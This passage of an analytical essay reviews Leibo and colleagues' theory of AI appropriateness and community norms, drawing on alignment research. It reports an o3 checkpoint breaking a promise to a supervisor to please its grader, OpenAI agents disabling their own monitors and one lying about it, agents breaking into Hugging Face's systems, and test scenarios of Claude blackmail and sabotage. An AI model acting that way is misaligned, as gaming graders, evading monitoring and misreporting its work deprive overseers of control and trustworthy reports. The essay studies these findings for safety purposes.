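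This makes the second step more realistic but weakens the third. If force is one of the things that hold a society together, then imposing some people's values on others isn't enough to make a rule wrong. Desegregation, for example, imposed values on segregationists. A commenter made a similar point under the version of *Societal and technological progress* posted on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers who work on AI risk. The commenter thought that some practices are atrocities, and would rather oppose a community that considers them essential to its culture than compromise with it.

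Leibo and colleagues accept some common standards. They endorse widely shared condemnations of acts such as war crimes, which they regard as principles people defend to protect coexistence, and they want communities to customise AI only within "broader societal constraints". But somebody has to decide what those constraints are, and they will bind every community. The argument is therefore a good reason to keep the common standard short, but it gives hardly any support for having none.

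The four design principles of the 2025 paper fit this more modest conclusion:

1. **Contextual grounding.** The AI gets information about where it is and whom it is dealing with, under strong privacy protections.
2. **Community customisation.** Communities shape the norms of the systems they use.
3. **Continual adaptation.** The AI keeps learning what is appropriate from approval and disapproval.
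4. **Polycentric governance.** Users, app developers, platforms and regulators each make some of the decisions, an arrangement that the political economist Elinor Ostrom studied in human institutions.

The principles respond to a practical problem. A model that can't tell whether it is talking to one person in a quiet library or a group in a casino has to behave as if it were in the library. Leibo and colleagues say this is why chatbots are bland. They propose that many specialised systems branch off from one base model, whose provider would maintain the basic safety guardrails.

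All of this assumes that the AI does what people tell it to do. Suppose a hospital forbids its assistant to discuss patients with visitors. If the assistant drops the rule whenever a visitor is persistent enough, the rule is useless, whether it came from the hospital, a regulator or a philosopher. Leibo and colleagues partly grant this. In their 2025 paper, they assume that developers will have made their best effort at technical alignment and that some misalignment will remain, and they ask how to keep that misalignment from causing violent instability.

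In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, distinguishes two problems that are often both called "alignment". "Goal alignment" is whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal that people set it, and "value alignment" is whether it holds to high-level principles when its instructions are unclear or the situation is new. Leibo and colleagues argue mainly about whose principles those should be. Answering that question would not solve the separate problem of getting a system to hold to any principles at all.

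### Do models trained on people want what people want?

In 2024, Leibo and colleagues thought this technical problem had become much easier. They wrote that early theorists expected powerful AI to come from planning or reinforcement learning, and therefore to have alien goals and a poor grasp of what people mean. In a standard example from 2016, a cleaning robot has to throw away stray sweet wrappers but keep stray phones, and its designer struggles to write a reward function that captures the difference. A language model already contains the knowledge that a phone probably belongs to someone, and people can simply tell it to act like a human janitor. Leibo and colleagues described the old King Midas parables, in which a machine grants a wish too literally, as far-fetched. They wrote that when a user tricks a chatbot into breaking its rules, the failure looks more like an actor forgetting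 which part to play.

Leibo and colleagues based this on the observation that the most powerful systems of the time had come from learning to imitate human language, not from reinforcement learning. That observation was already becoming outdated when the paper appeared. Three months earlier, OpenAI had released o1-preview, which it trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and developers have greatly expanded this kind of training since.

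In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested what such training does to a model's aims. A model that tries to do what its developers want behaves identically to one that tries to please its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Distinguishing the two models requires a case where the grader rewards something else. Telling the model in a prompt that it is in such a case works badly, because a capable model may suspect a test.

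They therefore fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks. In the documents for one copy, the grader rewarded some behaviour f and OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The documents for the other copy reversed the two. The measure is the difference between the copies in how often they do f:

gap = rate of f (grader wants f, leadership does not) − rate of f (leadership wants f, grader does not)

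A model that follows its developers gets a negative score, one that follows the grader gets a positive score, and one that follows neither scores around zero. Putting the developers and the grader in opposition also rules out the innocent explanation that the model guessed its user would like whatever the grader likes.

The researchers applied this to saved versions from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then found that it couldn't finish the job without it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives these figures:

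| Version of the model | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken the promise about as often before it read any of the documents, so by default it behaved as if the grader cared only about finishing. The late versions also sided with the grader more than the early ones did on coding tasks, where the choices were harmless matters of style. The gaps between users, leadership and an invented EU law changed comparatively little, which suggests the model had not just become generally more obedient to authority.

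None of these versions is the o3 that OpenAI released, and the strength of the trend varies between tasks. The experiment measures only how much the models' behaviour depends on what they believe the grader rewards, so it doesn't show that they have a secret aim of their own. But it does show that a network that began by imitating people can come to pursue something its developers did not intend.

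The result raises another difficulty for the theory. Højmark and colleagues ran a test much like the theory's memory test for a sanction, and the late version of o3 responded strongly. It had learned to attend to approval, as AI should according to the theory, but the approval came from the grader. A system that keeps learning from a community's approval and disapproval could go wrong in the same way, by learning what gets approved when somebody is checking.

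Less controlled evidence comes from systems in use. ABC News (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, reported two incidents that OpenAI disclosed in October. One agent switched off automatic alerts to the company's security team while making a repair. It had earlier been told not to send messages while searching the workplace chat, and treated this as a reason to suppress the alerts. The other agent, while moving a program, removed its monitor to match a reference version, then told the user that it had not removed it. Both had considered whether to keep the safeguards. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

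These incidents are weaker evidence of strange goals than the o3 experiment. OpenAI suggested that the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence and admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. A hurried human programmer might stretch an instruction in the same way and lie about it too. More generally, Pachocki writes that a model whose thoughts seem aligned can learn to bend them to suit a difficult objective if developers train it hard enough to achieve that objective. He also gives an example of how unevenly norms carry over to new situations. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, they kept to a rule against manipulating people but ignored the spirit of their other rules.

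The 2024 claim holds up only on understanding. Models grasp what people mean far better than the early theorists expected, and nobody has to program the difference between a sweet wrapper and a phone. The late version of o3 understood what it had promised, and its written reasoning often made the choice explicit. In another test, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data showed a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model reasoned that it should answer 4. Leibo and colleagues prefer to call that inappropriate. The description is accurate, but it would not have led anyone to predict the answer, whereas a theory about reward would.

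### Is survival a goal everyone shares?

In a footnote to the original paper, Leibo and colleagues deny that preventing AI from killing everyone is a goal thin enough for all cultures to accept. Their evidence that the goal is controversial is that people argue about it. They see this as an argument over whether to spend resources now on preventing a future catastrophe or on other priorities, such as caring for the sick, preventing concentrations of power or protecting what people hold sacred. They regard the priorities of those who worry about extinction as the thick morality of one subculture, which other people may tolerate without wanting to invest in it.

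In their slides, Moore and Gottlieb ask whether people could at least agree that an AI should not kill all of humanity to make paperclips. A dispute over how much to spend on preventing this does not show that they couldn't. Residents of a town can argue every year about the fire brigade's budget although none of them wants the town to burn down. Many people who oppose spending on AI risk also think the catastrophe is unlikely, which is a disagreement about facts. Leibo and colleagues mention such sceptics but put more weight on differences in values.

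The goal of alignment can also be minimal. A LessWrong commenter quoted an essay in which Yudkowsky sets aside exact human values and says he would settle for a decisively useful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. That standard would threaten few, if any, cultures' ways of life.

In the 2025 paper, Leibo and colleagues give a better version of their answer. They accept that the arguments about extinction have merit, but object that "prevent human extinction" stops being neutral once someone turns it into a plan, because the plan has to specify which near-term sacrifices are acceptable and who makes them. Some people also put sacred values above survival. Every participant may hesitate to start for fear that the others won't join, and once a plan is running, each can enjoy the safety while leaving the sacrifices to others. Pachocki's essay supports this.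 He thinks that no laboratory has solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hopes for voluntary slowdowns until there are common safety standards. This would require companies and governments that distrust one another to cooperate, which they could fail to do even if they share the goal of survival.

Leibo and colleagues take a similar approach to power-seeking AI. They expect some agents, human or artificial, to seek power, and want institutions that prevent any one of them from getting too much. This works only if someone can monitor and sanction the agent. One LessWrong commenter thought that getting an AI to follow human norms even after it had become too powerful to sanction would be much the same achievement as giving it a minimum of human values. A powerful AI might also manipulate the feedback it receives. Leibo and colleagues answer that designers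 should build decentralised mechanisms that become stronger under attack, but they don't explain how such a mechanism would work, and OpenAI's agents weakened their monitors while doing ordinary programming.

Another commenter, who expected fully autonomous superhuman AI before 2028, complained that a theory of polite chatbots misses the point. Leibo replied that inappropriate behaviour by AI takes the form of rudeness for now, but that the possible harm will grow as people give AI more authority. The original paper forecast that societies made up only of AIs are unlikely on Earth, and he conceded that this doesn't really follow from the theory.

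### Mistakes, conflicts and goals

Much of the LessWrong discussion concerned a distinction that Leibo and colleagues borrow from the blogger Scott Alexander. A mistake theorist thinks people who disagree about politics or morals have made errors that information and argument could correct. A conflict theorist thinks such people often want incompatible things. Leibo and colleagues consider themselves conflict theorists and see much of alignment research as mistake theory.

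Several readers thought this did not describe their views. One wrote that values are "free parameters", so rational people can have any values at all, and that Yudkowsky's proposal concerns acting where human values happen to agree. Leibo answered that values are not free, because conventions, norms and institutions produce them. He added that agreement between human values is always measured by particular people in a particular culture, and that the result would look like imposition to an outsider. This is a fair criticism of any attempt to put Yudkowsky's idea into practice. It applies equally to Leibo's own proposal, since particular people would also have to decide which groups count as communities and which constraints bind them all.

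Another reader suggested judging outcomes by whether people are happier with them in hindsight than they would have been with the alternatives. Leibo objected that nobody can coordinate around something they will only know afterwards. The reader replied that the test was for choosing between paths on which people coordinate about equally well. Used that way, the test avoids the objection, and it would give the theory a way to tell whether a procedure for settling conflicts is producing good results, which the theory currently lacks.

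A commenter then argued that people who accept the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent of any intelligence can have almost any goal, are already conflict theorists, because they expect a hostile AI to have different goals rather than to be making a mistake that a good argument could fix. Leibo replied that orthogonality need not lead to either theory, and that his own argument contradicts a strong version of it, since preferences change with the social processes around a person.

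Two questions are mixed up here: whether humans would agree after enough reflection, and whether an intelligent machine would share human goals. Someone can consistently believe that humans would agree and that the machine would not share their goals. The claim that surroundings shape preferences also does little to refute the orthogonality thesis. If goals come from training and experience, two equally intelligent systems with different training can end up with different goals, which is most of what the thesis asserts.

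The same commenter also doubted that surroundings alone explain why a learner adopts norms. Hunters can watch animals follow the norms of their herd or pack for years without adopting any of them, because human biology gives people no tendency to do so. A learner therefore needs some disposition to adopt norms as well as exposure to them. In a language model, training on human text may supply that disposition, but the o3 experiment suggests that later training can redirect it towards the grader.

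## AI systems that follow the norms of different communities

When someone opens a chatbot, they know which company made it, but the chatbot has no information about who they are or what they want. Leibo and colleagues attribute the bland, corporate tone of chatbots to this lack of information. They consider needless refusals just as much a failure of appropriateness as offensive answers.

Leibo and colleagues' main example is a phone with two apps, a blue one labelled Tech Support and a red one labelled Comedy Writing Assistant. Both run on the same language model, and either could do the other's job. But a user who opens the red one has accepted the norms of comedy. If they ask it about a broken printer and get a joke, the mistake seems to be their choice of app.

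An app's purpose, the date, the news and local holidays are easy to give an AI system as context. Age, race and other social identities also affect what people find appropriate, but they are more sensitive. For instance, automatic filters often rate drag queens' posts as toxic because the posts contain insults that the community uses playfully. A filter with information about the speaker could allow these posts, but it could also learn to discriminate. Leibo and colleagues would start with public information, and they hope that users will reveal much of the rest by choosing one app or community over another.

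### Can a model use the context it gets?

Leibo and colleagues expect models to behave appropriately in many more situations once developers put the relevant facts into their prompts. This assumes the models have already learned the norms for those situations.

AI models can largely predict which everyday behaviours Americans consider appropriate. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus. They recruited 555 Americans, each of whom rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 then estimated the average rating for every scenario. Its estimates were off by 0.68 points on average, and no participant's ratings came as close. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each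 beat at least 96% of the participants, even after the researchers rounded the models' estimates to whole numbers, as participants' ratings had to be.

The comparison favours the models, because they predicted an average while the participants gave their own judgements. Strimling and colleagues reply that a judgement of appropriateness is itself an estimate of a shared standard. That is partly true, but someone can mind kissing in cinemas more than most people do without being mistaken. The models also tended to err in the same direction as one another. GPT-4.5 predicted a rating of 2.7 for reading in church, but the participants' average was 6.4, possibly because they thought of hymns and prayers.

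Results for other countries are much worse. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies had rated 150 scenarios. They asked four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to estimate each society's average rating. The models' estimates differed between societies by less than half as much as the real averages did. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were more permissive. The correlation between estimates and survey results across societies averaged only 0.23 to 0.33, depending on the model, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-5 did fairly well on kissing (0.62) and hardly better than chance on talking (0.07).

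Prompts in the local language helped a little, but no model reproduced the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia. When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to those they gave for the United States. The survey's participants were mostly students and did not represent their countries, although asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its accuracy.

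This is evidence against the idea that context in the prompt is enough. The user's region is the first item on Leibo and colleagues' list of useful context, and these models made poor use of it. But it strengthens their case for letting communities teach the systems directly.

Norms for people may also differ from norms for AI. In an experiment reported in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants judged ways of dividing money with someone who had no say. They considered an equal split the most appropriate, whether a person or a language model made it, but tended to rate splits as less appropriate when the model made them. A system that perfectly predicted what people accept from a human could still be wrong about what they will accept from it.

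### One base model, many versions

Under Leibo and colleagues' proposal to branch many systems off one base model, one developer might make a comedy assistant for a religiously conservative country and another for a secular one, while a web forum trains a moderator on its own rules and history. Others could adapt these versions again. Authority over the result would lie at four levels, in line with Ostrom's idea of polycentric governance:

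| Level | What it decides |
|---|---|
| Individual users | How their own assistant treats them, within the limits set by others |
| Communities and app developers | What is appropriate in their particular setting |
| Makers of base models | Fundamental safeguards and guidelines for the apps built on the model |
| Governments | Standards for the technology and for how the other levels govern it |

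Individual users get the least authority because appropriateness concerns groups. A user might program an assistant to use racist slurs in private, but once it talks to other people, their group's norms apply.

A developer can give a model explicit norms as text. The text may be a standing instruction at the start of every prompt, such as "don't insult users", or a passage that the software retrieves from a database when relevant. The model learns implicit norms through training that changes the network's weights, such as fine-tuning on examples or reinforcement learning from people's ratings. Leibo and colleagues think that written rules work best for broad prohibitions, and that training, though slower and more expensive, handles fine distinctions better.

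The distinction between implicit and explicit norms carries over only loosely from people to AI systems. For people, it depends on whether a community can put the norm into words. Constitutional AI, in which an AI applies written principles to produce the training feedback, counts as implicit because it changes the weights, even though anyone can read the principles.

The content of the training matters a great deal. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They then trained copies of it on different material and measured how often each still misbehaved.

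| Additional training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 3% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | about 1% |

The advice conversations were the least like the tests, yet they also gave the best results on a broader automated audit. Training on situations that closely resembled the tests improved test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues used stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the values Anthropic intends Claude to have. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

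A community that only clicks "approve" or "disapprove" gives its system examples without reasons, the kind of training that carried over worst to new situations in the study by Kutasov and colleagues. The community would do better to explain its verdicts. But according to the theory, many norms are arbitrary, and people can give little reason for a norm such as wearing black at a funeral. Kutasov and colleagues studied conduct that almost every community condemns, so their results don't show how well a forum's peculiar customs would carry over.

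The base model's maker may also have more influence than the division of authority suggests. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before fine-tuning them. Models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values depending on which documents they had been trained on. Two communities could therefore give the same feedback and get different systems if their base models had been trained on different documents.

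### Learning from approval and disapproval

Because norms change, Leibo and colleagues want AI systems to keep learning from sanctions while in use. A "sanction now" button would be simple but crude. Systems could instead detect approval and disapproval in what users write, or detect when users end a conversation. Systems could also learn from how people correct one another and from records of whom moderators banned.

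People could teach such a system the wrong things. In 2016, a group of users deliberately trained Microsoft's chatbot Tay to make offensive remarks. Leibo and colleagues recommend testing systems against coordinated attacks, judging which users are trustworthy, and delaying the use of a newly learned norm until it has passed safety checks. These measures would help against hostile users, but would help less with a system that learns to produce whatever its graders rate highly, as the late version of o3 did.

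Machines can sanction people too. An AI teacher might tell off a disruptive child, and a chatbot's refusal can already feel like a reprimand. Somebody has to decide which behavior the machines sanction, and a government could require every chatbot to correct impolite users. Leibo and colleagues find this prospect dystopian, but admit that their reaction comes from their own society's norms and that other societies might welcome such a law. They suggest looking for ways to make this kind of interference harder, which is one of the few times they take a position on what a norm should be.

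Norms could also evolve among machines that communicate with one another. Machines would copy norms imperfectly, and the norms that made communication more efficient would tend to spread. The machines might enforce these norms by cutting off one another's access to data, computing power or networks. If humans had no way to sanction the machines, and new models were trained on text that older models had written, the norms could drift away from human values.

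Leibo and colleagues suggest giving AI systems whose owners nobody can identify a legal personhood like that of corporations, so that courts can sanction the system itself. This argument doesn't depend on whether the system is conscious. But a fine works on a corporation because it has assets to lose, and an AI would need something comparable to lose.

### Many systems, or one that represents everyone?

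Researchers in pluralistic alignment also start from the fact that people's values differ. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish several versions of the idea:

- **Overton:** the model presents the whole range of reasonable answers.
- **Steerable:** the model adopts a particular perspective on request.
- **Distributional:** the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.
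- **Jury:** a benchmark scores answers by combining the separate judgements of a group of people. Unlike the other three, this is a way of testing models.

Leibo and colleagues dislike the last of these names because real jurors are supposed to apply the law and ignore their own preferences. They mainly object that most of this research tries to make a single AI represent diverse views. They think this problem is much less pressing if people can choose among many AIs, and that a decision's legitimacy may matter more than how well it combines everyone's preferences.

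The two proposals do not differ sharply. Sorensen and colleagues also wanted users to customise AI within guardrails, and they would steer models towards the perspectives of groups with a shared culture, among others. Leibo and colleagues treat steerability as a tool for personalisation, but a community could use it just as well.

Since then the two approaches have moved closer together. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) studies organisations that each steer a model towards their own policy, which is close to what Leibo and colleagues proposed. In one domain, some models followed the policy much more faithfully than others, yet their decisions were similarly accurate. A community that checks only its system's answers might therefore miss that the system is applying someone else's values.

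Other researchers still pursue a single model. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to give many perspectives, as an alternative to an earlier method that combined a base model with separate models for different communities. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, keeps the Overton, steerable and distributional categories but adds the question of whether the judgements of a whole population, a country or a subgroup count as the standard. The 2024 proposal remains distinctive because communities would control their systems as well as see their views reflected in the answers.

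A community that adapts a finished chatbot may have to restore variety that earlier training removed. Sorensen and colleagues also compared language models' answers to an international opinion survey with people's answers, before and after the models' usual alignment training. They used a distance that is zero when the two sets of answers have the same distribution. For the larger of two Llama 2 models, the distance rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for American answers and from 0.40 to 0.55 for Japanese answers.

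### Who sets the limits?

Commercial developers already offer a version of this arrangement. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, separates fixed rules from defaults that developers or users can change. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* ranks the company's authority first, the developer's second and the user's third. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a model should refuse to help anyone build a bomb, but should generally agree when a user asks it to mock them, even though by default it should not be abusive.

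This is enough for the comedy app, but it falls short of polycentric governance because one company writes the rules that bind everyone else. A community can shape an app's instructions only if it develops the app or can persuade the developer. Leibo and colleagues suggest that governments could add sentences to a model's constitution, such as a ban on defamatory speech. They also want developers to disclose any norms they impose centrally.

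The hardest case Leibo and colleagues consider is an extremist social network that instructs its chatbot to deny the Holocaust. They say that whether the base model's provider should prevent this depends on the circumstances and the law, and that the affected groups could help to write a policy that respects small communities without crossing other people's red lines. The theory offers little further guidance. Denial may be appropriate by the network's own norms, so the reason for forbidding it has to come from outside, either from the norms of the wider society or from a moral judgement that doesn't depend on anyone's norms.

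Enforcement is a separate problem. A provider can cut off a customer who uses the model on the provider's computers, but it can't cut off someone who has downloaded the weights and can train the safeguards away.

### Who does the teaching, and who can leave?

All members of a forum benefit from a well-trained moderation bot, even if they never give it feedback, so each may leave the training to others. Leibo and colleagues reply that people who sanction others show their commitment to the group and earn its trust. They add that companies that sell apps have a financial reason to maintain them, and that successful volunteer projects such as Wikipedia offer designs to copy. However, members can earn trust only through feedback that others see. This favours public rebukes over private ratings, so the bot may learn the norms of the members who most enjoy rebuking others.

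People who dislike a community's norms could move to another. Leibo and colleagues draw on the economist Charles Tiebout's 1956 model, in which residents choose between towns according to the public services they offer. Leibo and colleagues expect this kind of competition to improve AI systems, and even to discourage harmful discrimination, because a community that permits it would attract few newcomers. That seems optimistic, since some groups attract members because they exclude certain people. They also concede that Tiebout's model only works if people can move easily, and leaving a network may be hard for someone with close friends there. Users can easily replace a comedy app, but an employee who objects to the office's AI assistant may have to change jobs.

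Sorting people into like-minded communities could also strengthen their prejudices. Chatbots often agree with whatever a user seems to believe, and a system that learns from its users may amplify their biases. Leibo and colleagues describe a man who exchanged racist memes with a friend as a joke and came to believe them within six months. They point out that the friend could have been a chatbot. Forcing chatbots to be neutral may not help, because in experiments, showing social media users more opposing views either had no effect on polarisation or increased it. Leibo and colleagues recommend that companion chatbots reflect the norms of the wider society as well as their user's preferences, and gently object when the user violates those norms.

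Leibo and colleagues also offer the reassurance that a chatbot's answer, unlike a social media feed, doesn't show users what their friends think. This is true of a general chatbot, but not of the community systems they propose. A bot that has learned from a group's approval and disapproval does show members what the group thinks, and an extremist network's bot would do so every time it answered a question.
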